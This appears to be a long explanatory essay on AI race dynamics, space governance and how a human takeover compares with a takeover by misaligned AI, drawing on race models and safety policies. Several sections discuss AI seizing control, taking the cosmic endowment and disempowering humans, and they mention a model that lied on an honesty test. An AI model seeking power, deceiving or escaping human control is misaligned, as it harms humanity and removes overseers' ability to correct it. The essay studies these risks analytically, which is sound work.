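They do not explain how to check that the trigger has been reached, and money would be a poor measure. One per cent of the world economy is a little over $1 trillion, and 80,000 Hours cites a forecast that the private space industry will reach that size by 2040. Satellite internet and other ordinary services might therefore reach the trigger before anyone had built a swarm, while robots that built more robots and sold nothing might barely appear in economic statistics. A limit in watts would be easier to enforce, because telescopes could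 detect the heat from a large swarm.

MacAskill gives the example of a rule that no country or company may harness most of the Sun's output this century. Such a limit might apply too late to help, because a swarm of solar collectors that doubled every eight months would be only eight months from completion when it reached half of the Sun's output. If the limit were 0.1%, other countries would have about six years to respond before the swarm reached half.

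He favours temporary arrangements that would expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless governments renewed them. Countries may accept these more readily than permanent ones. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, which helped to attract countries other than the United States, and a permanent agreement took effect about nine years later.

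MacAskill acknowledges that countries might waste resources competing for influence before each renewal. An expiry date on a ban could also be dangerous, since any country that opposed renewal could wait and then take what it wanted. A ban would be safer if it stayed in force until governments had agreed on a replacement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose requiring a high degree of international consensus for missions beyond the solar system. This would give people time to decide, with help from superintelligence, how to settle other stars. MacAskill also mentions Ord's idea of allowing only missions that inspectors have verified as scientific. Forethought's plan to put a guard on every probe might require waiting longer, until technology had almost stopped improving.

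Such a clause might be easy to add to a treaty because so few governments care about other stars yet. 80,000 Hours suggests that countries might even support it to look cooperative while giving up little. But a promise that requires no sacrifice now is weak evidence that a country will keep it once it can reach other stars.

Checking launches would also become harder with time. The self-copying payload that Armstrong and Sandberg imagined weighs only 30 grams, so inspectors could miss one hidden in a scientific probe. An unannounced launch would be easier to notice today, because accelerating 30 grams to half the speed of light takes about as much energy as a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb releases. That would be a tiny share of a Dyson swarm's output, so inspectors would need access to the launch equipment before anyone had a swarm.

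### Would a dominant state obey?

Sceptics expect superintelligence to make all of this irrelevant, just as it might make property claims irrelevant. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could lawfully leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving a year's notice. And if AI remains under human control, it may soon devise better rules than anyone can write now.

The history of space law partly supports the sceptics. *Space Security* (Byers and Boley, 2023) describes how an American nuclear test in space in 1962 disabled six American, British and Soviet satellites. The three countries banned such tests a year later, and the ban has held because it serves the interests of every country with satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, but the United States withdrew when it wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. *The Outer Space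 Treaty Won't Save Us* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the institutions built to govern space during the Cold War no longer do their job.

Supporters reply that the rules would be most useful before anyone had a decisive lead, when they could help other countries recognise a grab early and act together against it.

Suppose a state can have half of the solar system's resources under an agreement, or try to take everything and get nothing if others stop it. If it values twice the resources twice as much, it will try when it thinks the others have less than a 50% chance of stopping it. If a clear law brought more countries into the opposing coalition and raised that chance from 40% to 60%, the state would do better to keep the agreement. But if a decisive lead had already cut the chance to 1%, doubling it to 2% would not change the state's decision.

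A state with satiable values might keep the agreement even then. By the formula used earlier, its satisfaction would be 0.998 with half of the resources and 0.999 with all of them, so it would risk breaking the agreement only if the chance of being stopped was below about 0.1%.

Clear rules could also increase the danger of war. A country that feared its rival's swarm would find it easier to justify an attack if the swarm was illegal. Vague rules are risky too, because both sides might believe the law was on their side, and the country building the swarm might not expect anyone to fight over it. A limit set well below the point where a swarm would let its builder dominate would at least give governments time to negotiate before anyone had to choose between attacking and giving in.

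The law has a better chance of restraining a company, as long as the company's government is still more powerful than the company. SpaceX needs the American government's permission to launch from the United States, and the government could make a limit on solar collectors a condition of that permission without waiting for the United Nations. It would have less reason to do so if it expected to benefit from the company's lead. MacAskill describes the American government as currently very permissive about private mining in space.

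## Does racing make it more likely that humans lose control of AI?

Fear of falling behind gives governments a reason to leave their AI companies alone and gives companies a reason to skip safety work. Rendall and colleagues point out that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race would leave less time to work out how to keep AI from becoming misaligned, draw money and researchers away from that problem, and make it harder for the United States and China to work on it together.

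### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, regardless of the losers' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster, such as a loss of control.

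A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and that e is 0.5, so each values the other's success half as much as its own. If both took full precautions, the stronger team would win, which would be worth 0.5 to the weaker team. But the weaker team could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would be worth almost 0.7 to it. The stronger team therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.6, the level at which the weaker team no longer gains by overtaking. To overtake then, the weaker team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth slightly less to it than losing, since losing gives it a 60% chance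 of a success it values at 0.5. The stronger team still wins, but with a 40% chance of disaster.

In general, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety is

s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team. In the example, raising e to 1 would increase the chance of disaster to 70%, and lowering it to 0.3 would remove the danger completely.

The table uses the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive to show the average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

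| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility between teams always increases the danger, and adding more teams usually does. If there are n teams, one that doesn't know how it ranks against the others expects to win 1/n of the time, and its own carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins. So the more rivals a team has, the less it loses on average by taking a risk.

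Adding teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. When μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 5 and e, the enmity between teams, is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. But Fearon found that secrecy about strength makes wars more likely. Inspections might reassure a government that feared a surprise, but they might also show the leading developer that a rival was close, giving it a reason to cut corners on safety. However, inspectors could also enforce a limit on speed, and the teams would then no longer choose their precautions independently.

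The percentages depend on the assumption that each added unit of safety reduces progress by exactly one unit. Nobody has measured this trade-off, so the percentages are not forecasts. If thorough testing takes weeks and the leader is a year ahead, the leader can finish all of it and still be ahead.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms that have limited resources, rather than unequal skill. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

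Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to benefit from AGI. Above it, firms expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well race and hope to win.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 10. If two equal firms race and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, each can expect

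0.8 × 10 ÷ 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 2

If five firms race and the risk is 40%, each can expect

0.6 × 10 ÷ 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8

All five firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm dropped out and this reduced the risk only to 35%, that firm's expected payoff would be −3.5, so it stays in.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this situation a "suicide region". It argues that even the risk of existential catastrophe would not deter competitors from racing, contrary to the logic of nuclear deterrence. This claim seems too strong if a competitor's own decision affects the risk. In the example, dropping out lowers the risk by five percentage points, so a firm would drop out if its loss from a catastrophe were greater than 24. A small company among many can tell itself that dropping out would not affect the risk, but the United States or China could hardly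 believe that.

In the 2026 model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. If there are fewer firms than a critical number, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but if there are more, the risk rises. A government that limited every firm's computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model also supports a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

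*Racing to the Precipice* likewise recommends merging teams. In both models, mergers reduce accidents, but neither includes the danger that one of the remaining developers might use its AI to dominate everyone else.

The models differ most in their assumptions about motives. Armstrong and colleagues allow teams to care who wins, so building trust makes the race safer even if the number of teams stays the same. Teams in their model cannot drop out, and all they lose in a disaster is the success they might have had. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count the harm of the catastrophe itself, so they can show firms racing towards something they expect to regret. In their model, if one firm can convince its rivals that it will move slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too.

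States face a wider set of dangers, including war. In a 2025 RAND model, states weigh the first-mover advantage from AGI against the risks of uncontrolled AI, new weapons and conflict between great powers. The model suggests that states will continue to have an incentive to speed up, but it leaves out much of the real race's complexity.

### What a cosmic prize changes

A developer that lost control of its AI would lose the cosmic endowment, so the size of that prize does not necessarily make everyone reckless.

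Suppose a developer and its rival are equally likely to win, and each has an 80% chance of keeping control of its AI. More safety work would raise the developer's chance of keeping control to 95% but lower its chance of winning to 40%.

| Outcome | If it hurries | If it takes more care |
|---|---|---|
| It wins and keeps control | 40% | 38% |
| Its rival wins and keeps control | 40% | 48% |
| Somebody loses control | 20% | 14% |

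A developer that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster considers only the top row, so it hurries. A developer that doesn't mind who wins adds the top two rows together and takes more care, because the total is then 86% rather than 80%. The better choice changes when e is 0.75. Making the prize a thousand times larger does not change that threshold, because it multiplies the value of winning and the loss from a disaster equally.

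The size of the prize starts to matter once the developer counts other things that a disaster would destroy, such as the lives of everyone on Earth. If the prize is worth V, those other things are worth D, and e is 1, the developer gains 0.02V and loses 0.06D by hurrying, so it hurries only if V is more than three times D. A company might therefore take more care when competing for next year's sales than when competing for galaxies.

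If e is 0.5, however, taking care gains the developer 0.02V as well as 0.06D, so a larger prize makes care more attractive. A cosmic prize can therefore encourage or discourage care, depending on how hostile the developer is.

Competition for the long-run future can also increase that hostility. Two companies competing to sell software might each much prefer the other's success to a disaster. But if each has resource-linear values and believes that the other would waste the universe, e could be close to 1, meaning that each considers the other's success almost as bad as a disaster. It could even be above 1 for someone who would rather humans lost control than see a particular rival win, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

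Sharing the prize would lower e. Suppose two governments have the satiable values used earlier, and each is certain to get at least 1% of the universe whoever wins. The loser would be about 91% as satisfied as the winner, so e would be 0.09. In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ at 1, this would cut the chance of disaster from 67% to 9%. For governments with resource-linear values, the same guarantee would cut it only to 66%. They would need a much more equal split for the same reduction. An exactly equal split would bring e to zero because neither side would get more by winning.

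Companies could do something similar with a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to the 2013 model. OpenAI's old limit on investors' returns had some of the same effect, since it reduced how much its owners could gain by winning.

Without a rival, a developer that cared about the far future would have almost no reason to skip a year of extra testing, because so few galaxies would move out of reach in that time.

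People may hold back from using a dangerous technology if it could also harm them. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites an argument that armies have seldom used biological weapons partly because the weapons could infect their own side. The danger of losing control of AI may restrain developers less, because they can convince themselves that their own systems are safe.

If the developer in the table were overconfident and believed that its AI already had a 95% chance of staying under control, it would see little point in more safety work. If it also believed that its rival was careless, winning quickly would seem safest. Its rival could believe the same about it. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought that falling behind was unacceptable.

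### Have developers become less careful because of rivals?

The clearest case is Anthropic, a leading AI developer with a reputation for caution. Its old safety policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards required at each (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place. On 24 February, it released a new version of the policy that dropped this promise (Anthropic 2026).

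According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reasoning that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This closely resembles the reasoning in the 2013 model, where a careful team that slows down too much loses to a less careful one. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

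A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons might also blame its rivals. An essay defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. But according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements.

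Other developers have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and that some had made their conditions depend on what competitors did. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The institute campaigns for stronger safety measures and relies mainly on public documents, but its claims about published policies are easy to check.

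Showing that rivalry caused a particular release is harder. Gallagher describes how xAI, Musk's AI company, adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher also argues that OpenAI released a coding model in February 2026 without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. Competition could explain both decisions, but so could a company's wish to earn money sooner or avoid the cost of extra work.

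Rivalry can also make products safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to spend heavily on preventing many kinds of accident, because buyers dislike products that fail. It finds more evidence that firms neglect research on catastrophic risks, including a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, finds that demand for safety depends on whether a company sells to consumers, businesses or governments. Customers have much less reason to pay one supplier extra to prevent a disaster that would harm everyone, especially if another supplier could still cause it.

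There is a large gap between this evidence and the models, because both models are about how much safety a developer gives up to move faster, which nobody outside the companies can easily measure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on a better product. Whether a company keeps a promise to pause doesn't settle the question either, since it could drop the promise and still hire more safety researchers, or keep it and cut its testing short.

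The institute's grades fit the 2013 model's result that weaker teams take fewer precautions when each team knows only its own capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are among the most capable developers, received the highest grades, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. But wealth could also explain the difference, since richer companies can afford more safety staff and publish more about their work. Even the leaders got no better than a D+ for their plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, so being ahead does not seem to have made them very safe.

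On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow development of the most advanced AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect such appeals from firms trapped in a race, since a rule that binds everyone would let each firm spend more on safety without falling behind. But David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

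Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead of China. The 2013 model gives almost exactly this result when everyone's capability is known, with the leader's safety proportional to its lead. A rival can therefore make the leader less careful by narrowing the gap, even without overtaking it. Amodei described the rivalry in terms of national security and did not mention other stars, so developers can feel this pressure without caring about the cosmic endowment.

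One proposal did spread as the 2026 model predicts. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. The proposals for slowing down still depend on competitors, and to some extent governments, acting together.

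## Is the wrong human winner as bad as a misaligned AI?

A developer that cuts safety work to stay ahead accepts a greater chance of losing control of its AI in return for a smaller chance that its rival wins. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each outcome would be. Many people who study AI risk think misaligned AI would be the worst outcome. Others think a dictator with superintelligence could be as bad or worse.

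### How much risk is a victory worth?

Suppose a government values a future it controls at 1 and a future run by misaligned AI at 0. There is a 10% chance that somebody loses control of AI. If nobody does, the government has a 50% chance of beating its rival. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 80% but also make loss of control more likely.

If the government values its rival's victory at 0.9, then without racing it can expect

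0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855

If racing adds x to the risk of losing control, it can expect

(0.9 − x) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = (0.9 − x) × 0.98

The second figure is larger only if x is less than about 0.028, so racing is the better choice only if it adds less than about 2.8 percentage points of risk. A government that considered its rival's victory worthless would accept up to about 34 added points, which would more than quadruple the original risk.

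If the rival's victory is worth r and the misaligned future is worth m, racing pays when

x < 0.27(1 − r) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2r − m)

The table shows the largest added risk, in percentage points, that the government would accept. A value of −1 means the AI's future is as bad as victory is good, perhaps because it contains much suffering.

| Value of the rival's victory | Misaligned future worth −1 | Worth 0 | Worth 0.2 | Worth 0.5 |
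|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| 0 | 15 | 34 | 45 | 90 |

The answer depends on how much the government would lose if its rival won compared with how much it would lose if AI took over. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the answer is 34 points, whether the government thinks both are worthless or both are half as good as winning.

The answer also depends on how likely loss of control already is. Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. Even if a rival's victory were worthless, someone who put the existing risk at 95% should accept at most 1.9 percentage points of added risk in order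 to race, because the winner would probably lose control anyway. Someone who put it at 5% could accept about 36 points.

All these figures assume that the rival does not speed up in response. If it does, the two sides may add to the risk and end up with even chances again.

### Why misalignment might come first

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it makes little difference who builds one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) expected that if programmers working for al-Qaeda built the first, they would fail to give it the goals they intended, and it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. A well-meaning university researcher who made the same kind of mistake might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Everyone would die in either case, and Yudkowsky worried more about the researchers because they were far more likely to build a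 superintelligence first.

He also considered what an AI should do if its builders could control it. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agreed. If people would rather have another system in charge, the AI would replace itself with that system.

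One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's goals. He suggested imagining what advice you would give to a programmer who shares none of your values and ignores any request to favour you by name. In his example, al-Qaeda programmers could not persuade an atheist American to build an AI that followed the Qur'an. At best, they could hope he would consult the considered wishes of everyone in the world instead of trusting his own. Yudkowsky concluded that the terrorists should follow this advice themselves, and so should he.

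If two rivals both planned to do this, each could value the other's victory at nearly 1, and racing would not be worth even a small added risk. But Yudkowsky said he did not know whether two such careful projects would still have something to fight over. He also accepted that his method might let 80% of humanity strip the other 20% of any influence. As a safeguard, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted result and could stop the AI from going ahead.

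The proposal would be hard to use in a race. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as something to do only if you are extremely confident that you can align an AI with complicated goals, and the first developers to build superintelligence may not be that confident. A rival would also struggle to check that a developer had really built an AI to serve everyone, so a promise to do so would be no easier to believe than a promise to share space.

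Yudkowsky thought that arguing about the AI's goals mostly distracted from the technical work. He told members of his mailing list that they would have to donate $10 to his institute for every 48 hours they spent speculating about what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be.

Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, accepts that a small group might have to act on its own to stop everyone else from destroying the world with AGI. But he argues that the group should then hand decisions about the long-run future to a process that leaves room for moral progress. If the builders of AGI do their job properly, he writes, "it shouldn't matter who does the job". He thinks it would be a tragedy for any society today to lock in its values, just as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs 2,000 years ago.

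Soares expects anyone capable of solving alignment to be sensible enough to give the power away, and he says all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to find a way to do so. This is weak reassurance about a race between companies and states, because the researchers who solve the problem may not be in charge, and a government that took over their project might not share their competence or principles.

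A commenter replied to Soares that no process is neutral, because someone must choose whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them. Another participant expected people to converge on important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. They would not need to agree about everything else, because space has enough resources for different groups to live as they like. That should satisfy people with satiable values, but those with resource-linear values would still care how many galaxies went to each way of life.

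### Why the winner might matter

Karnofsky contrasts two ways of thinking about advanced AI. In what he calls the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from haste. He ranks four possible transitions from worst to best:

1. Misaligned AI spreads through space in pursuit of its own goals.
2. Rival human groups with advanced technology rush to multiply and expand, or go to war.
3. Governments negotiate a division of space and agree on rules for it.
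4. Everyone delays irreversible steps while people decide together what they want.

In the "competition" frame, who leads matters most. The government of the leading country could decide how to regulate an explosion of new technologies, and perhaps whether anyone else had a say. Depending on which government it was, it might entrench its own power permanently or leave the largest questions open. Caution can even be a reason to want a particular country to win, since a country with a clear lead could slow down to make its AI safe without falling behind.

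Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition. They find it exciting to help the good side beat the bad side, they can make money by building AI faster, and they tend to be too sure which side is good. When he asked which governments were least likely to use AI to entrench one group's power, he could not name any that he felt great about.

Overconfidence of this kind can greatly change how much risk seems worth taking. A government that values its own victory at 1 and its rival's at 0.5 would accept 15 percentage points of added risk in order to race. But if a small faction might seize power after the victory, so that winning is worth only 0.6 to the country's citizens, they should accept only 4.7 points.

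In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares a person or small group using AI to seize control of the world with AI seizing control for itself. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the work a rough research note.

He starts from the view that AI models at the time of writing were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a child.

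But the comparison should be between the AIs and the people that would actually seize power, who are probably worse than average. Davidson thinks this selection could count more heavily against AI, because its values are harder to predict. Some invented scores show why:

| | Score of the best 90% | Score of the worst 10% | Average of all | Average if only the worst 10% seize power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
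| AIs | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| Humans | 5 | −5 | 4 | −5 |

The average AI here is better than the average human, but an AI takeover is four times as bad as a human one.

Davidson then argues that this exaggerates the problem, because an AI does not need bad goals to seize power. An AI that cared only about results would want control even if those results were good. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make AI accept human control, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals. If half of the AIs that took over in the example had good values, their average score would be −5, the same as for the humans.

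Selection could also favor bad human rulers, because the people most willing to seize the world may be unusually callous and self-obsessed. Some may be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in AI. A human ruler might also mishandle threats or dangerous technology, although advice from AI could prevent this. But a ruler who already had total power and unlimited wealth would have less to gain by mistreating anyone.

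The case for AI is weakest in assuming that future systems will resemble those of early 2025. Davidson acknowledges that developers may train later models mostly on automated tasks such as programming, which reward productivity rather than kindness. An AI whose main goals were steady progress and efficient use of resources might do very little with the universe that people would value. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst outcome, except for a victory by people who deliberately inflict suffering. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

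Davidson's comparison is also about dictators, but a rival country could win without producing one. If the rival kept its courts and elections, or left other countries alone, its victory could be far better than a takeover by a dictator or a misaligned AI.

### Are humans misaligned with one another?

A third view is that the fear of the wrong human winner and the fear of misaligned AI have the same source. In *An even deeper atheism*, an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether a common argument for fearing misaligned AI applies equally to people.

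According to that argument, human values are fragile. If a superintelligence remade the universe to suit goals that were only slightly wrong, almost everything worth having could disappear. For example, an AI that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever.

This could happen because two sets of goals can lead to the same choices in familiar situations but completely different choices in extreme ones. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines near San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it does not matter which line you take. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on the other side of the map. Similarly, someone who wants to maximise happiness and someone who only wants to minimise suffering might support the same charities today. If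 they controlled the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might prefer it empty.

People already differ in ways like this. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky would see no value in a future where people had wonderful experiences in a simulation but no contact with reality, while some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with it. If value is as fragile as the argument claims, most humans may be "paperclippers relative to each other", as much a threat to what others value as an AI that wants only paperclips.

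Taken to its limit, this reasoning would lead you to trust only yourself, and perhaps not even your future self if a good book changed your mind. Carlsmith does not go that far. He believes that a great many humans would do much better with the universe than a paperclip-maker would, and that people's values might converge if they reflected long enough, though nobody has shown that they would.

The third view favours racing only for whoever would control the AI. If a rival's victory and a misaligned AI are both worthless, whoever would control the AI should accept up to 34 percentage points of added risk to win. But if human values diverge as much as the argument suggests, a citizen has little reason to expect a good future from their own president or a company's chief executive either, and so would gain little from their side winning the race.

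Carlsmith thinks the problem is largely about the balance of power. People have never all shared the same goals, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions prevent anyone from imposing theirs on everyone else. He adds that a balance of power would not be enough by itself. If AIs that were indifferent to people held nearly all the power, they might keep the peace with each other and still treat people terribly.

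A commenter doubted that adding powerful beings with different values is always harmful. Every birth adds someone whose goals differ from yours and slightly reduces your share of the world's power, yet few people would be better off if Earth's population were 800 million instead of eight billion. This seems right as long as the newcomers trade and obey the same laws as everyone else. The argument about fragile values is strongest when one person or AI can reshape everything, so dividing power should make human differences much less dangerous.

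### What if the most ruthless values win?

Dividing power brings a different danger, which Carlsmith discusses in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* If many groups compete for resources in space, those that sacrifice everything else for growth may win, even if nobody intended that outcome.

Most rivals in a wasteful race to claim the stars could agree to slow down. Even an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would join the agreement, because using up galaxies to expand faster would leave it with less metal to make them from.

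The harder case is what he calls "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for their own sake. Suppose that by burning a whole galaxy you could reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would hesitate, but a group with locust-like values would burn it gladly, and no agreement could persuade it to stop. (Carlsmith later regretted the label because it makes such beings sound like pests.)

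Good values could also be a handicap in other ways. People who refuse to lie or exploit others may lose to rivals who will do both. People who care about biological humans have to protect fragile bodies. A group that does not mind if its descendants' values change doesn't have to spend resources preventing it. A group that never considers whether its methods are cruel may expand faster than one that does.

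A ruthless group would gain little if extra fuel hardly makes probes faster and defenders have a large advantage. But if attackers have the advantage, peaceful groups would have to keep building weapons against rivals who enjoy arms races.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values or limits on how fast anyone can expand. This frightens him, because an authority strong enough to enforce such rules could become a tyranny or stop all growth and discovery. He is also unsure how bad a universe of ruthless competitors would be. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit each other, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, they might at least be conscious. Some people would see such a universe much as they see wild nature, as both beautiful and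 cruel.

Preventing any one group from winning could leave the future to whichever values spread fastest, which complicates the choice between a human winner and misaligned AI.

### Losing the universe but keeping Earth

Misaligned AI might take almost everything without killing anyone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this a likely result if companies continue on their present course and soon build AGI. In its scenario, AI takes nearly all of the cosmic endowment and leaves people a tiny share in which they can live very well.

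The reasoning is that a mature superintelligence would have no practical use for people, and so no reason to exploit them the way farmers exploit animals. Leaving them alone would take almost none of its resources, so it would need to care about them only slightly, roughly as much as most humans would care about an intelligent civilisation of octopuses that they could save with little effort. Training on human writing might be enough to produce that much concern.

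A commenter answered with an analogy he credited to Yudkowsky. Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that the same share of a $200 billion fortune would be about $90, and billionaires do not give $90 to everyone who wants it. An AI might also want to turn Earth into computers quickly, before arranging somewhere else for people to live. The essay's defenders replied that people do spend money to save endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty to preserve humanity.

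Even if the AI preserved humanity, it might not preserve the people now alive. In the discussion, the essay's author accepted that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Another commenter pointed out that people would survive without power only if the AI's concern for them fell within a narrow range. An AI that cared slightly less might let them die out, and one that cared slightly more might give them a real say.

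Humanity could lose the cosmic endowment without going extinct, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if people lived comfortably on a reserve on Earth that could never grow.

Someone with resource-linear values would see little difference between the reserve and extinction, because if the AI left people the Solar System, they would have only one star out of about 10²². *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes the loss to the people themselves, who could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. When the stars burned out, their small store of energy would run down, and they would have to shrink or die.

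Someone who cared only about people's comfort and safety might value the same future at 0.9. Racing recklessly still would not make sense, because that person should value a peaceful rival's victory just as highly. If both futures are worth 0.9, the largest acceptable added risk is again 34 points, but winning adds little value. The government in the example could expect 0.945 without racing and only 0.972 by racing with no added risk, so a modest chance of war would cancel the gain.

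People could also lose control without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human work and thought, voting and consumer choice could lose their power over governments and the economy. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if every AI faithfully served particular people or groups. Civilisation might still drift towards an outcome that nobody wanted, such as growth for its own sake. Even in a country that won the race and kept its AI obedient, citizens could lose their influence within a few decades.

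### How the two dangers compare

A person can use superintelligence to rule the world only if it obeys them, so progress in alignment makes a human takeover more feasible. Suppose there is a 40% chance of losing control of superintelligence, and a 20% chance that a controlled superintelligence leads to dictatorship. The overall chance of dictatorship is then 12%. If alignment research cut the chance of losing control to 10%, the chance of dictatorship would rise to 18%. The research would still be well worth doing, because the total chance of disaster would fall from 52% to 28%, but dictatorship would become the larger danger.

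A human regime might be easier to reverse than rule by a misaligned AI. If a dictatorship had a 10% chance of ending in each century, there would be a 65% chance that it had ended within a thousand years. Very few galaxies would move out of range in that time, so the regime could do very little harm to the long-run future even if it were dreadful for everyone who lived under it.

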